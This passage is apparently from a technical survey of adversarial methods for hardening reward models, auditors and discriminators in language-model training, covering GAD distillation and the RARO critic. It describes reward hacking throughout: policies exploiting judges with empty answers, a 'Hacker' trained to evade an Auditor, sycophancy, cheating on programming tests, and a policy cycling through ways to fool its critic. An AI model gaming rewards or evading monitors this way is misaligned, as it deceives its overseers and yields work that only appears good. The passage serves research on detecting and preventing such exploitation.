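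Fine-tuning the seven-billion-parameter model on the original graded answers had already reduced the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. The added negatives reduced it to 0.1% and made more difference in the worst case.

When the reward is 1 or 0, a policy gains from giving empty responses only if the judge accepts them more often than it accepts the policy's real attempts. If the judge accepts 67% of empty responses, a policy that solves half of the problems scores higher by giving empty responses. If the judge accepts only 2.9%, almost any working policy would score lower by doing so. The repair should therefore prevent this particular collapse, even though the judge still accepts some empty responses.

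However, the main tests use a fixed list of responses, and a policy trained against the repaired judge could learn to exploit other errors. The repair by Zhao and colleagues is like updating a GAN's discriminator once more and then freezing it again.

### Negatives from text edits

Developers can search for a scorer's errors before policy training starts, instead of waiting for a policy to expose them. The easiest way to get negative examples is to alter existing answers with a program. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on reward models and on two kinds of model that rank search results. Their program changed characters and words, swapped in tokens chosen using the scorer's gradients to raise the score, or inserted unrelated sentences. Training penalized the scorer whenever it scored an altered answer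 higher than the original.

Randomly edited answers require no new human judgments, because a random edit almost never improves an answer. Tamber and colleagues also trained scorers to withstand small changes to the vectors that represent tokens. This resembles the input noise used for GANs, except that the changes go in the most harmful direction rather than a random one.

The measure of exploitation was how often an automated search of up to 512 steps could edit a rejected answer to outscore the preferred one. Scorers that withstood one kind of attack often failed against others, and shorter searches made scorers look more secure than they were. Combining several kinds of negatives gave broader protection.

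Tamber and colleagues also report that reward models trained this way reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning and produced better policies. But their program makes only the kinds of edits that someone thought to include, while a policy can rewrite an answer completely. A reward model's success against the program's edits is therefore only indirect evidence of how it would handle a complete rewrite.

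### Negatives from an attacking policy

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a second policy to find answers that a reward model overrates. The difficulty is to recognize such answers without asking people. They used a second reward model, $R_2$, as a check on the target, $R_1$. The attacker earned

$$R_1(x, y) - \lambda R_2(x, y)$$

as long as $R_1$ scored its answer above the starting policy's average for that prompt, and a much lower reward otherwise. They set $\lambda$ to between 8 and 12, which drove the attacker towards answers that $R_2$ scored very low. They kept only answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly, paired each with an above-average answer from the starting policy, and labeled the attacker's answer as worse. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from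 scratch, and repeated the process once.

Disagreement was a good signal of a low gold score only in extreme cases. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's answers but only −0.05 on ordinary ones. This helps explain why disagreement can be used to find negative examples, even though subtracting it from the reward during normal training may mostly add noise.

The attacks worked on large reward models that ranked near the top of a public benchmark. Bukharin and colleagues counted an attack as successful when the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one but people preferred the ordinary one. The attacker succeeded 100% of the time against a model with 27 billion parameters, 83% against one with 70 billion, and 79% against one with 340 billion. Some of its answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. A Llama judge with 405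 billion parameters rated only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model as successful, so using it in place of people would have badly underestimated the attacker's success rate.

Ordinary policies trained too long against a reward model were much less effective attackers. In a test with a gold model, their answers met the same standard for only 8% of prompts, compared with 100% for the attacker's. Many of their answers were still good, with minor flaws such as excessive formatting. A dedicated attacker therefore finds more serious errors than an ordinary policy, but not necessarily the errors an ordinary policy would exploit.

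Hardening the reward model mainly delayed reward hacking. In training on real preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the test with a gold model, the peak gold score was only slightly higher. These runs are direct evidence that the benefit lasts through somewhat longer optimization, but not that it lasts indefinitely.

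The attacker had little success after two rounds, which shows that the new reward model could withstand this attacker, though it may still have had errors. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses any answer that both reward models overrate. Adding more than about 1,000 of the attacker's answers made the resulting policies worse, probably because the answers were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training.

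### An auditor that learns against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues kept the reward model frozen and trained a second scorer, the Auditor, to detect exploitation. They trained a policy, the Hacker, to get high rewards without being detected. The Auditor received the reward model's internal activations for an answer and estimated the probability that the answer's high score was genuine. The Hacker's reward was the reward model's score plus a multiple of the logarithm of this probability, the same $\log D$ reward used in adversarial imitation.

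The Auditor's positives were answers that people had preferred and that passed an independent check. Its negatives came from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers might be good, so Beigi and colleagues compared each one with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. They used the Hacker's answer as a negative only if it outscored the preferred answer and its activations in the reward model differed from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. This filter replaces a GAN's automatic labels, so the Auditor learns the filter's mistakes.

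Several remedies from GANs and imitation learning reappear here. A history buffer stored old exploits that the Auditor still missed. The Hacker trained against a slowly changing average of past Auditors, which discouraged cycling. After a warm-up period, the Auditor paused whenever it was already catching the Hacker, much like the discriminator in the Klask experiment.

Beigi and colleagues then froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on the reward

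$$R(x, y) \cdot A(x, y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's probability and $\gamma$ sets how severely suspicion reduces the reward. The table gives their results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy comes from a benchmark in which users dispute correct answers, GPT-4 identified cheating on programming tests, and separate tests measured the share of problems solved.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Cheating on tests | Problems solved |
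|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| No defense | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the gap between them comes from how the system used the Hacker's answers. Retraining the reward model on those answers reduced exploitation, but the separate Auditor reduced it further and kept almost all of the improvement in helpfulness. The policy still cheated on programming tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

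When an answer's score is negative, the combined reward formula would raise its reward if the answer looked suspicious, because multiplying the score by a small probability moves it closer to zero. Developers can avoid this by first shifting the scores so that they are positive, since only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful.

Beigi and colleagues argue that they can safely freeze the Auditor because the new policy puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did, which was trained specifically to evade detection. But the new policy also gets more reward when the Auditor's probability rises, so it too has an incentive to evade detection. The table has only one result per method, so it can't show whether exploitation would return with longer training against this second frozen scorer.

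## Language models distilled against a discriminator that keeps learning

A reward model stays up to date only if someone keeps judging the policy's new answers, and most of the repairs described so far stopped after one or two rounds. Distillation, which trains a student language model to imitate a stronger teacher model, doesn't need these judgments because each response can be labeled automatically by which model wrote it. A discriminator can therefore train on the student's newest responses at every step, as in a GAN. Researchers first trained text generators this way in 2016, and the results were disappointing for several years.

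### Text GANs and the trade of variety for quality

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) trained a small text generator by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's probability that a finished text was real as the reward. The discriminator could score only finished texts, so SeqGAN estimated the value of each token by completing the text several times from that point and averaging the scores. Before the reinforcement learning began, the generator learned to predict the next token of real text, and the discriminator learned to recognize the generator's first attempts.

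Seventy experts on Chinese poetry then judged whether people or machines had written each of 60 poems. They attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% for a generator that had only ordinary training and 60% for real poems. Training was stable only if the discriminator kept up with the generator. When the generator took many steps between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but the outdated discriminator then gave it a misleading signal.

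The poetry test measured only quality, which a generator can improve by producing less varied text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that any language model can do this without further training if its sampling temperature $\alpha$ is lowered. Sampling at temperature $\alpha$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\alpha$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

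Lowering the temperature of a generator with ordinary training beat the text GANs on their own test. On artificial data with an exact measure of quality, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and the best of three later GANs scored 6.91. The ordinary generator scored 9.40 at normal temperature, 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4, and 4.58 near zero, where it produces the same sequence over and over.

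Caccia and colleagues therefore compared models on quality and variety together, across a range of temperatures. On news text, ordinary training beat every GAN at every level of variety, even though the team had tried 300 settings for their own GAN and a sixth as many for ordinary training. The variety of the GAN's text dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best versions of the GAN had a long period of ordinary training and the smallest learning rate, which suggests adversarial training helped most when it changed the model little.

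*Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (2019) also found that ordinary training did best. The GAN in *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) came closer to ordinary training but didn't clearly match it. It did slightly better on one combined measure, but its text appeared less varied on another.

### Adversarial feedback for alignment

In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed replacing the reward model used in alignment with a discriminator trained on expert demonstrations as positive examples and the language model's own answers as negative ones.

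They compared the method with a conventional reward model and with fine-tuning on demonstrations, using two base models with 1.4 billion parameters. Evaluators rated answers to 30 prompts as bad (−1), average (0) or good (+1). The best adversarially trained model gained 5 points in total over its base model, while the best one trained with a conventional reward model gained 1. These differences are too small to show much, especially because the ratings were unreliable, with one adversarially trained model gaining 4 points according to people but losing 15 according to GPT-4.

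Zhang and colleagues also identified a flaw in the objective. It trains the discriminator to reject the model's answers even when they are good, which the discriminator can do only by using features unrelated to quality. The same problem occurred in Żołna and colleagues' experiments with robot arms. Zhang and colleagues limited the problem by training the discriminator on far fewer examples than the generator.

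Another version approximated tokens with continuous values so that gradients could pass through the discriminator. Its training collapsed, and the model either repeated one token or ended its answer immediately.

### Generative adversarial distillation

In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research applied adversarial training to much larger models. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a student model from a teacher that developers can access only through its text output. The usual approach is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses. The student never trains on its own responses, so it gets no feedback on the mistakes in them.

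GAD's discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra output layer that returns a score. It compares a teacher's and a student's response to the same prompt and minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, with the teacher always winning. R3GAN uses the same relativistic loss for images. Training has four steps:

1. Warm up both models for one pass through the data. The student trains on the teacher's responses, and the discriminator learns to prefer them to the student's.
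2. For each prompt in a new batch, have the student write eight responses.
3. Score the responses with the discriminator, and update the student by GRPO with a small KL penalty.
4. Pair each of the eight responses with the teacher's response to the same prompt, and update the discriminator. Return to step 2.

Steps 2 to 4 continue for two more passes through the data. Ye and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and rated both that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two ratings, so 50 means the student matched the reference. The table gives results on held-out prompts from the same source as the training data. The teacher scored 51.7 on these prompts and averaged 329 tokens per answer.

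| Student | Score before | Score, SeqKD | Score, GAD | Tokens before | Tokens, SeqKD | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

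GAD beat SeqKD for every student, and on three sets of prompts from other sources, though the differences were modest. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, scores of 49.2 and 50.8 correspond to ratings of about 7.7 and 8.3. Human annotators compared three of the GAD-trained students with their SeqKD and original versions. In almost all comparisons, they preferred GAD's response more than half the time and the other response less than 30% of the time.

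Ye and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time.

| Student | Training | Same source | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SeqKD | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| | GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| | GAD, no student warmup | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| | GAD, no discriminator warmup | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| | GAD, 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SeqKD | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| | GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| | GAD, ordinary GAN loss for discriminator | 47.9 | 46.4 |
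| | GAD, 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

Without its warmup, the discriminator lagged behind the student, and the student ended slightly worse than with SeqKD alone. Without the student's warmup, the discriminator could easily tell the student from the teacher at the start, which made its feedback less useful. Larger discriminators did not help, although they did make output more varied in Arora and Zhang's experiments with image GANs. *TAD* (2026), which distills robot policies, has no separate discriminator warmup. Its student first trains on a different set of demonstrations, so the discriminator may easily tell it from the teacher early in training even if nothing is wrong.

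### Why the student covers only some modes

In a toy experiment, Ye and colleagues used a teacher whose outputs formed several clusters among the numbers 0 to 9, and a student that could produce only one bell-shaped cluster. The SeqKD student spread its outputs over all the teacher's clusters and the gaps between them, while the GAD student concentrated on the clusters it could reach.

The optimal discriminator explains the difference. Its score is the log density ratio $\log \tau(y)/q(y)$ plus a constant, where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. Suppose the discriminator reaches this optimum for the current student $q_t$ and the student then takes one small step to raise its expected score. The direction of that step is

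$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\tau(y)}{q_t(y)}\right]\Bigg|_{q = q_t} = -\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \tau)\,\Big|_{q = q_t}$$

GAD therefore minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \tau)$, but only roughly, because GRPO also rescales the scores within each group. This divergence heavily penalizes responses the teacher would rarely give. SeqKD minimizes the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, q)$, which heavily penalizes missing any kind of response the teacher gives. The next table compares two possible students for an invented teacher that gives responses of kinds A and B 49% of the time each and nonsense the other 2%.

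| Student | A | B | Nonsense | $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \tau)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Broad | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.90 | 0.42 |

GAD's objective favors the narrow student, while SeqKD's favors the broad one. Favoring the narrow student may be sensible when the student is small, since a chatbot that produces nonsense 40% of the time is of little use. This preference also differs from the cycling in early GANs, because exactly reproducing the teacher would still be the best strategy for a student capable of it.

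But the main results for real students measure quality and not variety, an omission Caccia and colleagues criticized in work on text GANs. Ye and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.8, so a SeqKD student might have gained some of the same advantage from a lower temperature.

### Frozen and co-trained discriminators compared

Ye and colleagues tested whether the discriminator has to keep learning. In the frozen version, they warmed up the student for one pass, stopped training it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student began writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Training stayed stable when the discriminator was trained alongside the student. Ye and colleagues describe this as thousands of steps, but their total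 of about 2,400 includes the warmup. The adversarial part lasted about 1,600 steps, five times as long as the frozen version ran before its responses lengthened.

Apart from freezing, the two versions differed in how their discriminators were trained before the adversarial stage. The frozen discriminator had trained for two passes against a single fixed student, while the co-trained one had trained for one pass against a changing student. A better-controlled test would have used a frozen copy of GAD's own discriminator, taken after the warmup. The image experiment in *AdvFD* came closer to this, since it compared frozen and co-trained versions of the same feature network.

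A frozen discriminator also has a weakness that an ordinary reward model doesn't share. Suppose that response lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 tokens, and average 330 tokens for the teacher and 310 for the student. If the discriminator considers only length $L$, its optimal score is

$$\log \frac{\tau(L)}{q(L)} = \frac{330 - 310}{100^2}\,(L - 320) = 0.002\,(L - 320)$$

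A response of 1,300 tokens then scores 1.96, and one of the teacher's average length scores 0.02. The discriminator's model of the two distributions is correct, but its score rises with length without limit because the teacher's responses were slightly longer than the student's earlier ones. If the student's average reaches 350 tokens, an updated discriminator's score becomes $-0.002\,(L - 340)$, and the 1,300-token response scores −1.92.

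The experiment is therefore strong evidence against using a frozen teacher-student discriminator as a reward, but weaker evidence against using frozen reward models, whose training labels come from judgments of quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models also overvalue unfamiliar answers, but this may take more training steps to appear.

Even with the co-trained discriminator, every GAD student wrote longer responses than the teacher on all four test sets, by 13% to 33% on the prompts in the table above. An ideal discriminator would have penalized the extra length. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, so longer responses may have raised the scores.

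Ye and colleagues also reported only the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose response length fell within an acceptable range. This rule excluded any model that had begun to write extremely long responses. The published scores therefore describe training with a human safeguard against a failure that co-training should prevent. The stability comparison is unaffected because it followed the whole run.

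*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) trained a generator to write false answers that a detector would miss, while the detector kept learning from those answers. Co-training did not prevent reward hacking. The generator learned to earn the reward with answers that were not real hallucinations, and these entered the detector's training data with the wrong label. After the researchers added checks that each answer was a hallucination, the generator shifted to trivial answers and refusals, so they had to penalize those too. The student in GAD cannot cause this kind of mislabeling, because the label records only which model wrote the response.

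### Persistent negatives

GAD's discriminator trains only on the student's latest responses, so it can forget errors that the student has temporarily stopped making. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, Meta AI, 2026) adds a version of the history buffer used for GANs. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's response and a response from an earlier version of the student. The pooled comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra training. The student still trains only on its current responses.

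The pool changes what the discriminator learns to measure. If a share $\rho$ of its negatives comes from past students with distribution $h$, the optimal score becomes

$$\log \frac{\tau(y)}{(1 - \rho)\,q(y) + \rho\,h(y)}$$

plus a constant. Ma and colleagues give an example with two kinds of response. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the current student does the opposite. Without a pool, A's score exceeds B's by

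$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \log 16 \approx 2.77$$

Past students in the pool gave A and B equally often. With $\rho = 0.5$, the negatives are 35% A and 65% B, and the gap falls to

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.65} = \log 7.43 \approx 2.01$$

A still scores higher than B, but the scores change less in response to the student's latest shift. In this example, though, the smaller gap would make no difference to the student, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group with two A's and six B's, each A gets +1.73 and each B gets −0.58 whether the gap is 2.77 or 2.01. Ma and colleagues note that the pool can affect GRPO when there are more than two kinds of response, because it changes some gaps more than others.

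In a hypothetical example, the teacher answers correctly 90% of the time, answers falsely 5% of the time, and refuses the other 5%. The student has recently switched from false answers to refusals.

| Response | Current student | Past students | Score without pool | Score with pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 50% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| False | 1% | 40% | 1.61 | −1.41 |
| Refusal | 49% | 10% | −2.28 | −1.77 |

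The correct answer scores highest with the pool. Without the pool, the false answer does, because the student now gives that answer less often than the teacher does. Training would then push the student back towards the error it had just moved away from, as in the cycling of early GANs.

The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student in the two-response example now matches the teacher, giving A 80% of the time, while the pool still contains equal shares of A and B. The optimal score for A then exceeds B's by 0.77, although the student should no longer change. GRPO would turn this gap into a full-sized update and push the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues prove that pooling makes the scores more accurate only if it reduces their random error by more than the square of this bias. Their pool covers just 16 steps, which keeps the bias small but means the discriminator can still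 forget older errors.

The experiments used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and three language models as judges. Each row of the table averages results across four sets of prompts.

| Student | Judge | SeqKD | GAD | Persistent negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
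| | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Persistent negatives added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's averages. They helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these results are not independent because they share prompts and reference answers. Ma and colleagues started both methods from the same warmed-up models and trained each student with three random seeds, which are too few to estimate the uncertainty precisely.

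The table is also an independent check on GAD. Its advantage over SeqKD ranges from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge. Ma and colleagues had each model always choose its most likely next token, so a lower sampling temperature cannot explain the remaining gains.

In the one run for which they report details, the discriminator's accuracy was also steadier with persistent negatives. Before each of 748 updates, they measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the current student's. Its accuracy fell below 50% once with persistent negatives, compared with six times with GAD. Such dips were rare under both methods, and each method trained a different student, so the difference may not come from the discriminator alone.

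### A discriminator that still recognizes the student

Averaged over that run, GAD's discriminator correctly identified the teacher's response 89% of the time. If the student had matched the teacher, no discriminator could have done better than 50%. The accuracy even sets a minimum distance between them. Let $\delta$ be the share of the student's probability that would have to move to different responses to match the teacher's distribution. No discriminator's accuracy on such pairs can then exceed

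$$1 - \frac{(1 - \delta)^2}{2}$$

An accuracy of 89.4% therefore requires $\delta$ to be at least 0.54. Part of the accuracy may instead come from memorization, because the discriminator sees the same teacher responses in later passes. Measuring accuracy on held-out prompts would separate the two explanations.

If memorization accounts for little of the discriminator's ability to tell the student from the teacher, GAD's stability did not come from reaching the GAN equilibrium. Training ended after a fixed number of passes, when the student could still have raised its score. Some of the differences the discriminator detected probably had little to do with quality, since judges rated GAD students close to their teacher. Longer training could bring the student closer to the teacher in quality, or lead it to copy the teacher's stylistic habits.

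Persistent negatives raised the average accuracy slightly, to 90%, so their benefit did not come from making the student harder to recognize.

### Scores that are too similar within a group

A highly accurate discriminator can still give the student a useful signal, because GRPO compares the student's responses only with each other. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, argue that GAD's loss neglects this comparison. If the teacher's response scores 3 and two student responses score 0 and 2, the average loss is 0.18. If both student responses scored 1, it would be 0.13. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all the student's responses to a prompt get the same score.

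This seems to conflict with the optimal discriminator, which gives responses different scores whenever their density ratios differ. The optimum assumes that the teacher and the student can produce the same responses, so that each response appears among both positives and negatives. But long responses almost never repeat exactly, so in practice the student's responses get different scores only because the discriminator generalizes from similar responses.

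Cui and colleagues measured the effect while training a three-billion-parameter student. In about 8.5% of groups, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 15% of that across all responses at the same step. This share barely changed during training. In such groups, small errors in the scores can determine which response GRPO reinforces. For a smaller student, doubling the group size from 8 to 16 reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

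Their remedy has two parts. While the discriminator trains, an extra loss pulls each group's sorted scores $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(N)}$ towards evenly spaced quantiles $q_i$ of a standard normal distribution, centered on the group's mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(r_{(i)} - \mu - q_i\big)^2$$

The program also standardizes the scores before GRPO uses them and raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, which widens the larger gaps. Almost no flat groups remained other than those in which all eight responses were identical.

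The table gives scores from a Qwen2.5-72B judge, with GPT-5 as the teacher.

| Student | SeqKD | GAD | GAD with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 47.1 | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.4 | 46.1 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.0 | 46.5 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.0 | 42.6 | 44.7 |

Plain GAD's advantage over SeqKD did not extend to the smallest student, which did slightly worse with GAD. The two changes also depend on each other. With only the extra loss, the three-billion-parameter Qwen student scored below plain GAD after one adversarial pass (47.5) and above it after two (49.6).

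When a student's eight responses are equally good, spreading out their scores forces the discriminator to rank them by something irrelevant. Cui and colleagues tested the rankings by adding noise to the scores. With 10% noise, the top response kept its place 91% of the time, compared with 80% for plain GAD. The rankings were therefore more stable, but they could still favor the wrong response.

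## A language model that cycled through ways to fool its critic

GAD's discriminator scores a response without reasoning about it first. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained an AI judge that reasons through the problem before giving a verdict, and they kept training it alongside the policy. They presented the method, RARO (relativistic adversarial reasoning optimization), at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. RARO is meant for tasks such as analytical writing, where good answers exist but no program can check a new one. It trains on questions and expert answers, without the reasoning that led to those answers.

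### One model in two roles

A single model serves as both the policy and the judge, which Cai and colleagues call the critic. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and then answers it. As the critic, it receives the question with two unlabeled answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, and reasons about them before picking one as the expert's or declaring a tie. The table gives the rewards for mathematical tasks.

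| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question in a new batch.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, which determines the policy's rewards.
3. The critic judges a second set of pairs, half from this batch and half from a buffer of all earlier ones, and earns its own rewards.
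4. One GRPO update trains the shared model on both roles.

The starting point was a different goal, making the expert answers as probable as possible. Computing that probability directly would mean summing over every line of reasoning that could lead to an answer. Cai and colleagues instead treat the policy as the KL-penalized optimum for the current reward $r_\phi$. The gradient of the expert answers' log probability with respect to the reward's weights $\phi$ is then

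$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi]\Big)$$

so training should raise the reward of expert answers and lower that of the policy's. If $r_\phi$ is the probability that a critic labels a single answer as the expert's, following this gradient amounts to rewarding the critic for correct labels. The derivation does not cover pairs or ties, which Cai and colleagues added to make training stable.

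### Why judging single answers turns into guessing

In the single-answer version, the policy earns a reward of 1 if the critic labels its answer as the expert's and 0 otherwise. Once the policy matches the expert, the critic's labels become random, and GRPO reinforces whichever answers happened to be labeled as the expert's.

The tie option removes this noise. A critic that is less than 55% confident in its choice earns more on average by declaring a tie. When the critic cannot tell an answer from the expert's, that answer then earns 0.6 every time, so the reward does not push the policy to change.

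This argument describes the end of training, and the policies in these experiments were far from it. Suppose a policy solves 40% of problems that each have one correct answer. The correct answer then appears in every expert example and 40% of the policy's, so the optimal single-answer discriminator gives it 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71, and gives wrong answers 0, which is still a good signal. Pairs probably helped simply because when two answers to such a problem differ, one of them must be right, which makes the critic's check easier.

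In the full method, the critic settled into calling ties about 70% of the time after around 150 steps. If the policy solved about 40% of its training problems, at least 30% of all pairs were ties in which its answer was wrong. Those wrong answers earned the same reward of 0.6 as correct answers that tied.

### The cycle and the replay buffer

Cai and colleagues report that the policy learned to cycle through a fixed set of strategies for hacking the critic. They attribute this to the critic forgetting earlier strategies, as GAN discriminators do. They address it with the buffer in step 3, which keeps every past answer, whereas the pool in the persistent-negatives method covers only 16 steps.

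Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Eventually the critic returned a tie every time, and learning stopped.

The tie reward explains this final state. A critic that cannot reach 55% accuracy does best by always declaring a tie. Every answer from the policy then earns 0.6 and every verdict earns 0.55. GRPO therefore has no reward differences to reinforce in either role, and the critic has almost no way to recover.

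Cai and colleagues infer the cycling from these reward curves and give no examples of the strategies. A policy and critic can also cycle without forgetting, as in the Dirac-GAN, and a buffer of old answers would dampen that cycling too. The buffer's success is therefore good evidence for using one, but weaker evidence that forgetting caused the cycling.

### Which components clearly helped

Cai and colleagues tested each component by removing it and training a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They measured accuracy on 635 held-out problems. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the difference between two independent figures has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The last column divides each drop in accuracy by the larger error.

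| Version | Accuracy | Drop from full method | Drop in standard errors | Reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | – | – | – |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | 5.9 | 2.2 | Swings, then constant ties |
| No critic reasoning | 35.9% | 5.4 | 2.0 | Constant ties |
| No pairwise comparison | 36.9% | 4.4 | 1.6 | Highly variable policy reward |
| No tie option | 38.6% | 2.7 | 1.0 | – |
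| Separate policy and critic | 39.4% | 1.9 | 0.7 | – |

Without the buffer or the critic's reasoning, the method did no better than supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers, which reached 35.7%, although both versions still beat the untrained model's 29.6%. These two drops are reasonably clear. The drop without pairwise comparison is suggestive, and the last two could easily be chance. Cai and colleagues nevertheless describe every component as essential.

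All versions answered the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might distinguish them better. But the error estimates come from resampling the test problems and leave out differences between training runs, which can be large in adversarial training. Each reported accuracy also comes from the run's best checkpoint on validation problems, so the accuracy for the version without a buffer may predate the collapse.

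The exact tie rewards mattered little. Validation accuracy stayed between 40.2% and 42.0% when Cai and colleagues varied the critic's tie reward from 0.52 to 0.60 and the policy's from 0.2 to 0.6. They did not try a critic's tie reward below 0.5, where guessing would earn a higher reward on average than a tie.

### Comparison with verified rewards

A program can check answers to DeepMath and to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Cai and colleagues could therefore compare RARO with reinforcement learning on verified rewards, where a program gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column shows how much of that method's improvement RARO achieved without verified rewards.

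| Task and model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verified rewards | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 94% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 55% |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 59% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 60% |

The gap on Countdown is within the margin of error, while the gaps on DeepMath are clear. This is probably because a critic can check a Countdown answer with simple arithmetic but often has to solve a DeepMath problem itself to tell which answer is right. On Countdown, RARO also needed more training steps than verified rewards did, and each step took 15% to 32% longer across the two tasks.

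Choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy requires checked answers, and the tasks RARO is meant for do not have them. The comparison may therefore make RARO look slightly better than it is, much as GAD's checkpoint rule did for GAD.

The critic was also useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers per problem, then used the critic to judge a knockout tournament among them. This raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. However, picking the best of 16 is mild optimization, so the result does not show that a policy could safely train against the frozen critic.

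### Oscillation on poetry

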